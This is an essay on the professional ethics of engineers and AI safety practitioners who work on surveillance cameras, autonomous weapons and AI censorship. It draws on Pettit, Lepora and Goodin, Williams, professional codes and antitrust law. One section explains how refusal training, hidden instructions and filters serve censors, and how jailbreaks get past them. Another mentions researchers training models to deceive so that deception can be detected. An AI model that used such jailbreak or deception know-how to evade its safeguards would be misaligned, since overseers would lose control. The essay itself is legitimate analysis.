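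Mass surveillance could, in principle, meet Pettit's conditions. For example, a parliament could vote to allow face recognition at marches, with a judge approving each watchlist on evidence of violence and the police deleting everyone else's face data the same evening. Anyone the system flagged would learn why and could complain to a body with the power to change things. The marchers may still hate the system, but the police could not use it against them at will. Without the judge, the police could add organisers to the list. The hardest condition to meet is that people can challenge how the system is used, because a woman who never learns that a camera picked her out cannot contest it, though an inspector with full access could do some of this for her. Pettit's point about the kindly despot also counts against keeping a large archive of faces, even if the police seldom search it, because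 the people in it depend on the police continuing to leave them alone.

*Digital Domination* (2025) reports Sparks and Jayaram's argument that algorithms can reduce domination by removing officials' discretion, although they accept that algorithms can also make it worse. Software that applies one threshold to everybody may well be fairer than a tired officer picking faces out of a crowd. But somebody still chooses the threshold and writes the watchlist, and marchers can't see them do it.

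Pettit's conditions fit weapons badly, because they concern what a state may do to its own citizens. An enemy soldier did not elect the government, gets no hearing and cannot appeal. The soldier's main protection is the law of war, which commanders have to apply and which a court may later try them for breaking. A person who approves each target can check beforehand whether it is a soldier and can answer for the decision afterwards. It is less clear who answers for the decision when a weapon selects targets without human approval. It may be the commander who switched it on, the developer or nobody. Some weapons of this kind still raise little objection. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles can't wait for a person to approve each shot, and its targets are missiles rather than people. The worry is much greater when the weapon targets people and searches a wide area for hours.

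International law doesn't settle whether engineers should refuse to build autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

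In automated censorship, the government threatens the company that runs the chatbot, while a reader who asks about a massacre gets a polite refusal. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe Chinese rules from August 2023 that require AI output to match "socialist core values" and forbid it from harming the nation's image. By Nozick's conditions, the state coerces the company, but readers simply know less. The rules are law, and officials could follow procedure scrupulously when applying them. The rules would still fail the test of being open to challenge, and more completely than the cameras do, because they suppress criticism of the government that made them. A filter for bomb-making instructions is different if the rule is public and people are free to argue that it goes too far.

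Ball and Hackemann count a use of AI as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decisions. The second criterion is close to Pettit's idea and applies to companies as well as states. They accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, so their test covers only the clearer cases.

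### How a safety method becomes a censor's tool

Ball and Hackemann are mainly concerned with the methods of AI safety itself. Training that makes a model withhold dangerous content can also make it withhold lawful information. To train a model to refuse, a developer collects questions it should decline and has people mark refusals as the better answers. A second model learns to predict those marks, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well. None of these steps depends on the subject of the questions, so the same code would run if the developer replaced a question about growing anthrax with one about Tiananmen Square in 1989.

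The same is true before and after this training. Developers filter the text a model learns from, and a model can't easily supply a fact missing from that text. Chinese companies compile lists of keywords and remove material that breaks the rules, according to a Financial Times report that Ball and Hackemann cite. Western models also give censored answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because the state has shaped so much of the available Chinese text. For the later training, the Chinese regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

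Developers can add hidden instructions and output filters to a model that is already in use. Journalists watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Private owners can do this too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from his chatbot Grok that he disagreed with, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. These controls are cheap and quick to add, but crude. Grok praised Hitler after receiving an instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

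Hackemann points out in LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) that a model that declines to answer may have the knowledge but withhold it because someone aligned it to do so. Users often can't tell whether this has happened.

Safety researchers' share of the responsibility for this is less clear. The Chinese evidence shows that censors use similar methods, but not that they needed the research. Blocking keywords is an old technique, and a government can ban a foreign model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Safety research probably helps censors most by making restrictions harder to get round. Some people see jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's restrictions, as a way to protect freedom, like the virtual private networks that people use to get past national firewalls. If a censor adopts a technique that reliably stops poisoners from jailbreaking a model, it will also stop dissidents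 from doing so.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, citing reported suicides after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, criminals who would use an unprotected model, and the greater damage that more autonomous systems could do. They call for benchmarks that detect suppressed information in any model, with or without the developer's help. Red-teamers already know how to build such benchmarks. Ball and Hackemann also want independent auditors to see how developers align their models, and enough competing models that users can switch.

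### Complicity and the safety component

An engineer who builds only a safety component might say that any wrong is someone else's. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their 2013 book about such cases, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as those who pardon a wrong wholly in the past, are less than complicit.

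Hugo Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, recounts the exchange that the book starts from. After a medical talk in a war-torn country, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Her answer might spare a woman a disease, but it did nothing to stop the rape. Some safety components likewise make someone else's wrong less bad.

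The web essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their account of blame as a formula, which in shorter notation is:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility, which depends on how freely they acted, whether they knew they were contributing and whether they knew it was wrong. B is how bad the main wrong is, C is how much the person contributed to it, and S is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and therefore no blame, however large the theft. An engineer who dislikes what the client is doing has an S of zero but can still be to blame through the first term. The formula is not meant to be taken too literally, because the second term leaves out B, so sharing the purpose of a petty wrong adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre. Slim finds the framework "a bit clunky" but helpful,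 which seems fair.

C depends partly on how essential the contribution is. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin is complicit and makes an essential contribution, because the murder could not happen without it in any similar situation. A back-up assassin who never fires is also complicit, but his contribution is only potentially essential, since the murder would have required him if the first assassin had missed.

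Suppose the police list is full of organisers, and the engineer writes only a module that switches off alerts when the light is too poor. The module spares bystanders some wrongful stops. If the police would have run the cameras at dusk anyway, it only reduces harm. But if a regulator won't approve the system until false alarms fall below a certain rate, and the module achieves this, it also contributes to the wrong against the organisers, because every later stop of an organiser depends on it.

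The engineer is less to blame for being some distance from the harm, since an officer decides whether to make each stop, and for not sharing the chief's purpose. But the contribution is hard to reverse because the company keeps the code when the engineer leaves. Fear of losing the job makes the choice less free, though not nearly as much as being threatened with a gun would.

The engineer's complicity then depends largely on what they know. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the same framework to fertility doctors whose clinics promote unproven extras, and treat culpable ignorance like knowledge. An engineer is therefore still complicit if they could ask who is on the list but choose not to.

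The web essay's examples suggest where the limits lie. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to later harm but may be blameless, but consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are fully complicit. A safety practitioner who spends months with the police tuning the cameras to this particular list comes close to doing what the consultants did.

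Someone can be complicit without having acted wrongly overall. Stanbury and colleagues argue that a complicit person has a case to answer, and that the judgment depends on how they respond. They might challenge the practice, reduce their part in it, or at least openly admit and justify that part. Lepora and Goodin think complicity can even be the best option in a bad situation. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. Slim expects some readers to find this view too permissive. They have a point about ordinary jobs, where the person who decides that the compromise is worth it has a financial interest in keeping the job.

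### George the chemist

The usual argument against refusing is the replaceability argument, which holds that refusal achieves little because someone else will do the work. Bernard Williams gives a famous example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the chemist replies that the laboratory will continue anyway, and that if George declines, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will push the research along faster. The chemist is offering George the job partly because the other candidate's zeal alarms him.

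Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall results, implies that George should take the job. Williams objects that it makes this answer look obvious. Under the theory, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so the other chemist's research counts against George just as his own would. Williams starts from the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George's refusal doesn't make the other chemist do anything, because that man will be carrying out his own plans.

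Williams then argues that opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which George has built his life. Utilitarianism requires him to set it aside whenever someone else's plans change the calculation, so his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense".

A critic could call George squeamish for protecting his conscience while the weapons get worse. Williams replies that to accept this charge, George would have to treat his conviction as an unpleasant feeling, when he believes the work is wrong. That belief might be mistaken, but calling him squeamish doesn't show that it is.

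Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a second example, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and the captives are begging him to do it. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. A safety practitioner would be in a position more like Jim's than George's if a known fault were about to kill people and nobody else could fix it in time.

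People with any kind of conviction can also appeal to integrity. An engineer who has built her life around defending her country can do so when her colleagues press her to refuse. So the argument explains why George needn't take the job, but it doesn't show that everyone else should turn it down.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, being replaceable does not remove a person's complicity. If someone else would have done the work, the person's contribution was not essential, but it was still potentially essential, like a back-up assassin's.

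### Doing the sum

The replaceability argument is about consequences, so we can test it with made-up numbers. Let H be the harm a tool does if an engineer builds it as asked. If the engineer refuses, suppose there is a 0.9 chance that someone else builds it, and that the replacement's version does 0.95H of harm, perhaps because it is late or works less well. If the engineer stays, suppose careful work cuts the harm by a fifth. If enough engineers refuse together, suppose the chance that anyone builds the tool falls to 0.5.

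| Choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Build as asked | H |
| Refuse alone | 0.9 × 0.95H = 0.855H |
| Stay and cut the harm by a fifth | 0.80H |
| Refuse together with others | 0.5 × 0.95H = 0.475H |

Refusing alone is better than simply building the tool, even though whoever refuses will very likely be replaced. Refusing alone is slightly worse than staying and reducing the harm. Joint refusal is by far the best option.

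The result of the first comparison is easy to reverse. Staying leads to less harm than refusing alone only if it cuts the harm by more than 14.5%. If the chance of a replacement is below about 0.84, refusing alone leads to less harm. George's situation is worse than the one in the table because his rival is keener than he is. If a keen replacement would do 1.2H of harm, refusing leads to an expected harm of 1.08H, more than if George did the job exactly as asked.

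If joint refusal fails, the engineer has refused alone and ends up at 0.855H. With these numbers, trying it is still better than staying if its chance of success is more than about one in seven. Williams thought George's example would influence nobody, since George wasn't a public figure. Safety practitioners at AI companies differ from George because colleagues may hear of a refusal and join it, as has happened at some companies. The chance of finding a replacement also depends on what engineers expect of one another, as Davis argued. An explicit ban, such as some professions have on certain coercive work, could lower that chance before anyone had to refuse.

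The sum leaves out any good the tool does. If the cameras would also catch a man who was going to throw a petrol bomb, refusing loses that benefit, and a legitimate tool might do much more good than harm. The sum also treats harm the engineer does and harm a replacement does as the same, although Williams thinks the difference matters. It covers only one project, so it can't show whether staying makes the next one easier to staff. The estimate that staying will cut the harm by a fifth may also be biased, since it probably comes from someone who wants to keep the job.

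### The case for taking part

Anyone who accepts Pettit's conditions should want a state that meets them to survive. Pettit writes that republicans have always held that people need a state to protect them from external and internal enemies. A democracy that loses a war may end up under a government that meets none of the conditions. If the invader uses AI to find targets and the defenders' best engineers have refused to build such tools, those engineers have made domination more likely. They have also benefited from the defence that others provide. Davis's fairness argument, that people who benefit from a shared practice should do their part in it, can apply to national defence as much as to engineering. Nobody owes the army a particular job, and people do contribute through their taxes. But someone who enjoys the protection while condemning everyone who supplies it needs to justify doing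 both.

The other argument is that refusing leaves the work to less careful people. Armed forces will keep buying AI whether or not safety researchers approve. If everyone who worries that a system might mistake a wedding for a convoy leaves the project, only people who worry less will remain. This argument is especially strong for testing. An evaluator who shows that a targeting system fails in fog may prevent an attack on the wrong people, and generals have their own reason to listen because they don't want to waste missiles. Someone on the project can also object before the design is fixed, while someone who refused may not hear about the system until it is in the news.

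Pepper's worry about an "oligarchy of lawyers" applies to AI engineers too. An engineer who refuses alone can reply that she is withholding only her own labour and the government is free to hire someone else. That reply gets weaker as joint refusal gets more effective. Her critics, though, can't consistently argue both that refusing is futile and that it amounts to a veto.

These arguments support working for a state that roughly passes Pettit's tests, on a project where careful people can make a difference, but they give no reason to help a police chief who wants to end the marches.

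### Safety work as cover

A harmful project usually needs the approval of people who can't inspect it themselves, such as buyers, legislators and new recruits. A respected safety team reassures them, even if the team has no power to change anything. A practitioner on such a team may help the project far more through their good reputation than through their technical work.

A replacement could perhaps write equally good code, but if the customer won't buy without a credible safety team and few such teams exist, the chance that the project goes ahead without the practitioner might be 0.7 instead of 0.9. Refusing alone then lowers the expected harm to 0.665H, well below the 0.80H from staying. Staying looks best when the employer doesn't much need the practitioner's reputation but will still act on the practitioner's findings, a combination that can't be very common.

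A practitioner can look for signs of whether the safety work is cover, such as whether the team has ever delayed or changed a release, whether it may tell the buyer about failures or only the company, and whether a manager who overrules it has to give written reasons. A new team may not have found anything serious yet. But after two years in which every objection failed, it would be hard to keep believing that staying cuts the harm by a fifth.

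Refusal can also be partial. The engineer in the camera case could agree to measure false alarms but decline to tune the system to the list, or could agree to both only if a judge reviews the list first. An engineer who refuses completely still has to decide what they may do for a successor. Doctors have argued for years about a similar problem. The systematic review *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide* covers 58 articles, 32 of which discuss complicity, often in connection with duties to inform patients or refer them elsewhere.

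An engineer who refuses to write targeting code but spends two weeks explaining it to her replacement still contributes to the weapon, and she can't take the explanation back. If she leaves without explaining anything, her replacement may miss a fault that kills the wrong people. She could explain only what prevents accidents, but information that helps prevent a weapon from hitting the wrong target often also helps it hit the intended one.

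## What written codes and oaths require

An engineer deciding whether to warn somebody, stay or refuse can look up what a professional society expects of its members. Written codes matter a good deal on Davis's account of professional duty, because engineers learn from them what they may expect of one another, and they matter on the bargain account too. The Association for Computing Machinery published its current code with a letter from its president, who described the code both as a contract among professionals and as a public statement of their responsibilities to society (ACM, 2018).

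The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main learned society for AI researchers, adopted its code in January 2019 and took most of the text from ACM's. AI safety practitioners may also belong to IEEE, an international society of electrical and electronics engineers; the British Computer Society (BCS, 2022); or the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The table gives the main clauses of each code, with their numbers.

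| Code | Non-clients | Limitations | Colleagues | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Everyone is a stakeholder (1.1); avoid harm and report risks (1.2) | Full disclosure to "the appropriate parties" (1.3); thorough evaluations (2.5) | Respect their dignity (2.1); review their work constructively (2.4); raise breaches with them (4.1) | One's own ethical judgment is the final guide on taking an assignment (2.6); not building may be best (2.9) |
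| ACM | Same as AAAI (1.1, 1.2) | Same as AAAI (1.3, 2.5) | Same as AAAI (2.1, 2.4, 4.1) | Same as AAAI (2.6, 2.9) |
| IEEE | Public safety, health and welfare are paramount; promptly disclose dangers to the public (Article I) | Honest, realistic claims based on the data (Article I) | No false or malicious attacks (Article II); no retaliation against people who report breaches (Article III) | No clause |
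| BCS | "Due regard" for public wellbeing (1a) and for third parties' rights (1b) | Do not misrepresent or withhold information on performance, unless the law requires secrecy (3e) | Offer and accept honest criticism (2e); support good-faith whistleblowers (Appendix 1) | No clause; point out the risks when instructions conflict with one's judgment (Appendix 1) |
| NSPE | Public safety, health and welfare are paramount (II.1); notify the client and other authorities if a decision to overrule the engineer endangers life or property (II.1.a) | Put all relevant information in reports (II.3.a); omit no material fact (III.3.a) | Do not harm their careers falsely or maliciously; report unethical practice (III.7) | Withdraw if the client insists on plans below engineering standards (III.2.b) |

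AAAI and ACM members have the widest freedom to refuse work, but only NSPE members are ever required to. That duty depends on technical standards, so an NSPE member could keep working on a sound design for a bad purpose. The BCS code leaves out the purpose of the work on principle, since it governs individual conduct and "not the nature of the business".

AAAI changed one part of ACM's text that matters for surveillance. Under ACM's clause 1.6, members should use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights. Under AAAI's version, they should use it in accordance with the applicable laws. If a legislature allows face recognition at marches, an ACM member still has to ask whether it violates the marchers' rights, while an AAAI member who uses it lawfully has already complied with that sentence. Both codes also call for informed consent, which nobody could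 collect from everyone in a crowd of 50,000.

### The AAAI code and the camera case

Under clause 1.3, the engineer should fully disclose the camera system's limitations to "the appropriate parties", a term the code doesn't define. If it means only the company, the disclosure on page nine is enough. Clause 2.5 supports a wider reading, because it gives AI professionals a special responsibility to provide credible evaluations to employers, clients, users and the public. A police officer looking at an alert is a user, so the officer should presumably get an evaluation that covers dusk and rain. It's less clear that the engineer has to deliver it personally. Clause 1.3 also forbids members to speak for an organisation without its permission, so the engineer can't issue a corrected brochure without the company's approval.

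Clause 1.2 adds an obligation to report any signs of risks that might result in harm. If the organisation's leaders do nothing, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but only after careful assessment, because a misguided report can also do harm. The duty to report concerns inside the organisation is therefore much firmer than the duty to report them outside it.

Clause 2.6 is mostly about competence. A member who lacks the skills for a job has to tell the client, who can wait, find someone else or drop the project. The clause's last sentence makes the member's own ethical judgment the final guide in deciding whether to work on an assignment. The engineer's colleague who refused to work on the cameras could cite that sentence to her manager. It wouldn't stop the manager from firing her, and clause 2.3 would still require her to follow her organisation's policies unless she had a compelling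 ethical reason not to. Pepper would presumably dislike clause 2.6, since he doesn't want members to settle such questions by private judgment.

According to the end of clause 2.9, which is otherwise about computer security, not implementing a system "may" be the best option where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable. The 500 wrongful stops are highly predictable, but so are road deaths, and hardly anyone would read the clause as advice against building cars. The word "may" avoids that absurd conclusion, but it also leaves the engineer to work out the answer without much help from the code.

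Clause 2.5 is firmer. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the people responsible should reassess it frequently as its use evolves, or not deploy it. This applies to the most capable AI models, since testers can't yet rule out that a model has a given harmful capability.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

The worst conflict in the AAAI code is between reporting risks and keeping secrets. Clause 1.7 requires members to protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, and even then they may disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". These exceptions cover wrongdoing, but the daylight recordings are a danger that may not involve any, since the company may have broken no rule by testing in daylight. So if the company does nothing, clause 1.2 gives the engineer a reason to tell someone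 outside, but clause 1.7 forbids it.

The engineer could argue, somewhat circularly, that keeping the limitation from the police breaches clause 1.3, so the recordings would be evidence of a violation and the exception would apply. The code also binds individuals, not companies, so the engineer would have to name a colleague who committed the breach.

AAAI's code makes the public good the paramount consideration but does not rank its other principles. The preamble states that the code "is not an algorithm" and leaves members to weigh those principles thoughtfully. Putting the public good first helps when a company's profit conflicts with people's safety, but it helps less with confidentiality, which can itself serve the public by keeping companies willing to commission hard tests.

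The NSPE code comes closest to resolving the conflict. Members may reveal a client's information without consent when the law or the code authorises or requires it (II.1.c), and the code does require it when someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property (II.1.a). This exception matches the duty to report, although clause III.4 repeats the confidentiality rule without any exception. But NSPE wrote these clauses for people who design bridges and boilers, and II.1.a doesn't cover the usual harm to a marcher who is wrongfully stopped, which is some loss of liberty.

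The BCS code puts confidentiality ahead of disclosure. A member may withhold information about a product's performance if a lawful duty of confidentiality demands it (3e), but may disclose confidential information only with the employer's permission or where legislation requires it (3d). A law that merely allows disclosure wouldn't be enough. Yet Appendix 1 makes members responsible for supporting a colleague who blows the whistle in good faith, so a member might have to support someone who has breached 3d. The BCS specialist group for defence has its own code, under which members are to report concerns internally and avoid public statements that could "undermine public confidence in Defence". A member could hardly disclose publicly that a targeting system fails in fog without undermining that confidence.

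The IEEE code has no confidentiality clause to compete with its duty to disclose dangers promptly, but it doesn't specify who should be told. The clearest ranking of interests is in the Australian Computer Society's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2012), which put the public interest above personal, private and sectional interests. Members had to protect an employer's interests only where these did not conflict with their duty to the public.

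### Intended harm

When harm is an intentional part of a system, clause 1.2 of the AAAI and ACM codes requires those responsible to ensure that the harm is ethically justified. *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (Becker, 2018) traces this requirement to the third draft of ACM's code, where the drafters explained in a footnote that they had added it to make clear that members may work in the defence industry.

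The draft required members to minimise unintended harm but not intended harm. Becker pointed out that a team choosing between a bomb that disables electronics and a hydrogen bomb would have had no reason under clause 1.2 to prefer the first. The final text requires members to minimise all harm. Becker also proposed that someone outside the project should often have to approve the justification for harm, as an ethics board approves experiments on people. ACM did not adopt this proposal, so the builders of a weapon judge for themselves whether its harm is justified.

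Becker also argues that clause 1.2 fails the code's own test, because under clause 2.3 members should challenge rules that lack an adequate moral basis or cause recognisable harm. This argument seems to go too far, since a clause that permits justified harm doesn't make anyone cause it. Becker's complaint about outside approval is much stronger.

ACM's *Case Study* on automated weaponry applies the clause to an invented contractor, Q Industries, that sells crowd-monitoring drones. After protesters attack the drones, Q adds face recognition, then automatic tear gas and pepper spray, and finally agrees in secret to build lethal versions for several governments. Some of its engineers resign and plan to speak out, and Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM finds that the face recognition could suppress free speech and association, that the weapons would hurt innocent people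 without due process, and that the harm is not ethically justified. It approves of the engineers' decision to break their agreements, but it also considers the lawsuit justified, and under clause 2.3 the engineers have to accept the consequences.

So general clauses can produce a definite answer, at least when an ethics committee applies them to a contractor as bad as Q. The answer is hard on the engineers, who have to pay damages for doing right by the public.

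### What happens to a violator

Section 4 of AAAI's code treats violations as inconsistent with membership. A member who recognises a breach should consider reporting it to AAAI. The Executive Council or a committee may review the report, and AAAI may then discipline the violator. The most severe penalty the code mentions is expulsion. The preamble addresses all AI professionals, but AAAI can discipline only its members, not companies, and people don't have to join AAAI to test or sell a model.

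In August 2022, ACM's procedure was more elaborate. Complaints normally had to arrive within 180 days of the violation. Penalties included a letter of admonishment, bans from conferences or from publishing in ACM's journals, and expulsion. If a case went to the full Council, three-quarters of all its members had to agree. A publishing ban could do real damage to an academic's career but would have little effect on a red-teamer whose results appear on a company website.

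BCS members must report any breach by another member, and BCS can expel people. Many NSPE members could also lose their state licences, because the state boards that issue them have their own conduct rules. Researchers have tested whether codes change what people do.

### Bans on a named task

None of the five codes names a task that members must refuse. Two other American professions have gone further.

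In 2020 the American Institute of Architects forbade its members to design execution chambers or spaces for prolonged solitary confinement. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) recounts that the architect Raphael Sperry began campaigning for the ban in 2003 and that the institute rejected it in 2014. The main objection was a version of the replaceability argument: if humane architects refused the work, less humane ones would do it. Sperry and his colleagues replied that good prison design matters less when the people inside shouldn't be there. Prospect thinks the objection was especially weak for these two kinds of space, partly because UN officials regard prolonged solitary confinement as a form of torture. It is also hard to see how a humane architect would improve an execution chamber.

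In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association decided that psychologists could ethically help with national security interrogations. Most of the task force's members worked for the military or intelligence agencies. Many of the association's members objected, and in 2008 they voted in a referendum to keep psychologists out of detention sites that violate international law. The association's leaders still defended its record. In 2014 the journalist James Risen published new evidence of the association's ties to the interrogation programme, and it hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate.

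Hoffman reported in July 2015 that association officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the ethical guidelines loose enough not to restrict interrogators. Several of the people he named disputed this and sued for defamation. A month after the report, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The ban covers questioning, supervising and assisting, but not ordinary police questioning inside the United States, where a suspect can have a lawyer and go to court. Pettit's conditions would support this distinction.

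If Hoffman was right, the client wanted a vague code and got one. Nothing suggests that a client pressured ACM in the same way, and ACM's drafters gave their reason openly. But a code that requires only an ethical justification would do little to restrain a company that sells coercive tools.

No AI society seems to have an equivalent ban. The nearest thing is a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. By June 2022, 274 organisations and 3,806 individuals had signed it (D'Agostino, 2022, *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*). But signing is voluntary, and nobody can suspend a signatory who changes their mind.

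A ban would also be harder to write for AI. An architect can recognise an execution chamber from the plans, but the same face-recognition code can unlock a phone or identify organisers in a march, so a ban would have to name the use or the customer as well as the technology. Architects have this problem too, to a lesser extent, because the UN's rules on the treatment of prisoners count solitary confinement as prolonged after fifteen days, and the plans for a cell don't show how long a prisoner will be kept there.

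A professional society can also give specific guidance by publishing opinions on how its code applies to individual cases, as NSPE's Board of Ethical Review does. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) lists several opinions in which the board told engineers not to do something. In one, the board said an engineer could not delete emergency exit lights from a building's specifications to save money, even if a supervisor insisted. In another, it said an engineer could not write software that would understate the pollution from power generators. The board reached the second opinion by weighing the engineer's duty to the public against loyalty to the client. AAAI leaves that kind of weighing to each member. A few dozen opinions on AI testing might help practitioners more than a longer code would.

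### Oaths and personal principles

The versions of the five codes in the table all predate ChatGPT. Some older professions have begun to revise theirs. The Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, citing the rise of AI as one reason (ICE, 2026). Most of the newer proposals for the AI field are oaths.

Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath*, proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Suskind, a surgeon who had just watched her son recite the medical oath, offers her draft as a starting point for people who know the field better. Its nine promises include attributing the sources of training data, favouring human agency when unsure about harm, and asking before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks. The promise to ask about benefits and risks comes closest to a duty to non-clients.

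Unlike the codes, the Hinton Oath lists things that engineers must not build. Engineers taking it would promise not to create tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse, and not to build systems designed to deceive or manipulate, including deepfakes. Read literally, the second promise would prohibit some safety research, because alignment researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive so they can learn to detect deception. But an engineer could build the camera system without clearly breaking either promise. The oath also contains nothing specific about reporting test results or treatment of colleagues.

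The University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* is a public draft. Engineers would swear the oath before witnesses, either in the presence of God or in the light of truth and their own conscience. They would promise to make their work governable, describe it honestly, build with restraint, and work for the common good. The oath lists no forbidden tasks and includes no promise to refuse anything. The open letter that serves as its preamble commits signatories to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when conscience conflicts with the demands of their profession. It also acknowledges that people differ widely in how free they are to speak out. This is realistic about junior engineers who depend on their salaries, but the text would give them very little to show a manager if they objected to a task.

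The researchers and technologists D'Agostino interviewed disagreed about whether oaths are worth having. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist and visiting researcher at Google, favoured them because AI practitioners need no licence and may never meet the people they affect most. John Nosta, an adviser to Google Health, thought an oath was more of a "feel good" tactic than a solution. The computer scientist Daniel Roy thought the comparison with medicine was too weak to guide AI research. Medicine offers only modest support for oaths, since most medical schools no longer require the original Hippocratic oath, and the oath didn't prevent the Nazi experiments or the Tuskegee study. An oath might still make it a little easier for an engineer to object, because she can point to a promise she made in public. ACM's ethics committee encourages teachers to promote an existing oath, the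 Pledge of the Computing Professional.

Safety researchers have also written principles for themselves. In 2024 a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI after three years on its alignment teams published eight principles. They include seeking the broadest legitimate authority for risky decisions, not imposing serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, and seriously trying alternatives to a race. The researcher argued for having principles because a person inside a company may be misinformed or subtly biased, so a calculation of consequences that looks sound can be badly wrong.

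Other researchers liked the list but questioned its details. The researcher had suggested that benefits should be perhaps ten times the downsides, but gave up that margin after someone replied that hardly any responsible developer could ever act. Someone else doubted that wide public authority is good when public debate can be so confused. Most of the principles suit the people who run a company better than those who test its models, but the last one, noticing when you can no longer uphold your own principles, is useful to anyone. A tester could write down early on what would count as reaching that point, before two years of overruled objections have come to seem normal.

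### The antitrust limit on collective rules

A rule that a whole profession adopts might raise a problem under competition law, though a single engineer's principles do not. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing and most boycotts by competitors, as illegal per se and won't consider a justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Members of a profession often compete with each other, so a clause in their code can count as an agreement between competitors, and one that forbids them to make a certain product looks a lot like a boycott.

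In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court held that the ban on competitive bidding in the society's code was illegal. The society had argued that engineers who competed on price would submit deceptively low bids, do inferior work and endanger the public. The Court wrote that restricting competition because it may threaten public safety was "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The society's code still carries a notice that the clause has been rescinded. O'Keefe points out that the engineers' argument closely resembles the case for an agreement between AI companies not to race, which also rests on the claim that competition leads to too little spending on safety.

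The Court did leave professions some room. It accepted that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition, and that preventing deception is a proper aim for a code. In California Dental Association v. FTC (1999) it required a full rule-of-reason review of dentists' limits on advertising, because patients can't easily judge the price and quality of dental work. From these and other cases, O'Keefe infers that a professional rule can get this more lenient review if it meets three conditions:

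1. A professional body issues it.
2. It does not directly affect prices or the level of output.
3. It tries to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than professionals.

O'Keefe argues that a ban on building unsafe AI could plausibly meet all three. AI engineers could form or join a professional body, the ban would set no prices, and engineers know better than their clients whether a system is safe. Although refusing to make something cuts its output to zero, he argues that courts worry about limits on output because sellers use them to raise prices, and engineers who refuse to build something have nothing to sell. He compares the ban to the rules that stop doctors from giving unscientific treatments. In Wilk v. American Medical Association (1983), an appeals court declined to treat such a rule as illegal per se, though the association had used it against chiropractors.

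O'Keefe claims only that there is a respectable argument for lenient review, not that the ban would survive it. The medical association in the chiropractors' case got lenient review and still lost when the case went back to the trial court. An AI society could improve its chances by how it writes the rule. The Supreme Court has been more favorable to private safety standards that rest on objective expert judgment and come from a process that excludes people with a financial interest in the result. A committee full of employees of the largest AI companies would not meet those conditions.

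The third condition is hard for rules protecting non-clients to meet, because the benefit has to go to customers. A danger to outsiders doesn't count as the relevant market failure, however serious it is. A ban on unsafe AI might pass, because a faulty system usually harms the buyer too, but a ban on coercive tools would have a much weaker case. The police chief who wants to end the marches knows what he is buying, so a rule that protects the marchers doesn't correct any ignorance on his part. The architects' ban has the same weakness, since a state that orders an execution chamber knows its purpose, though nobody seems to have challenged the ban in court.

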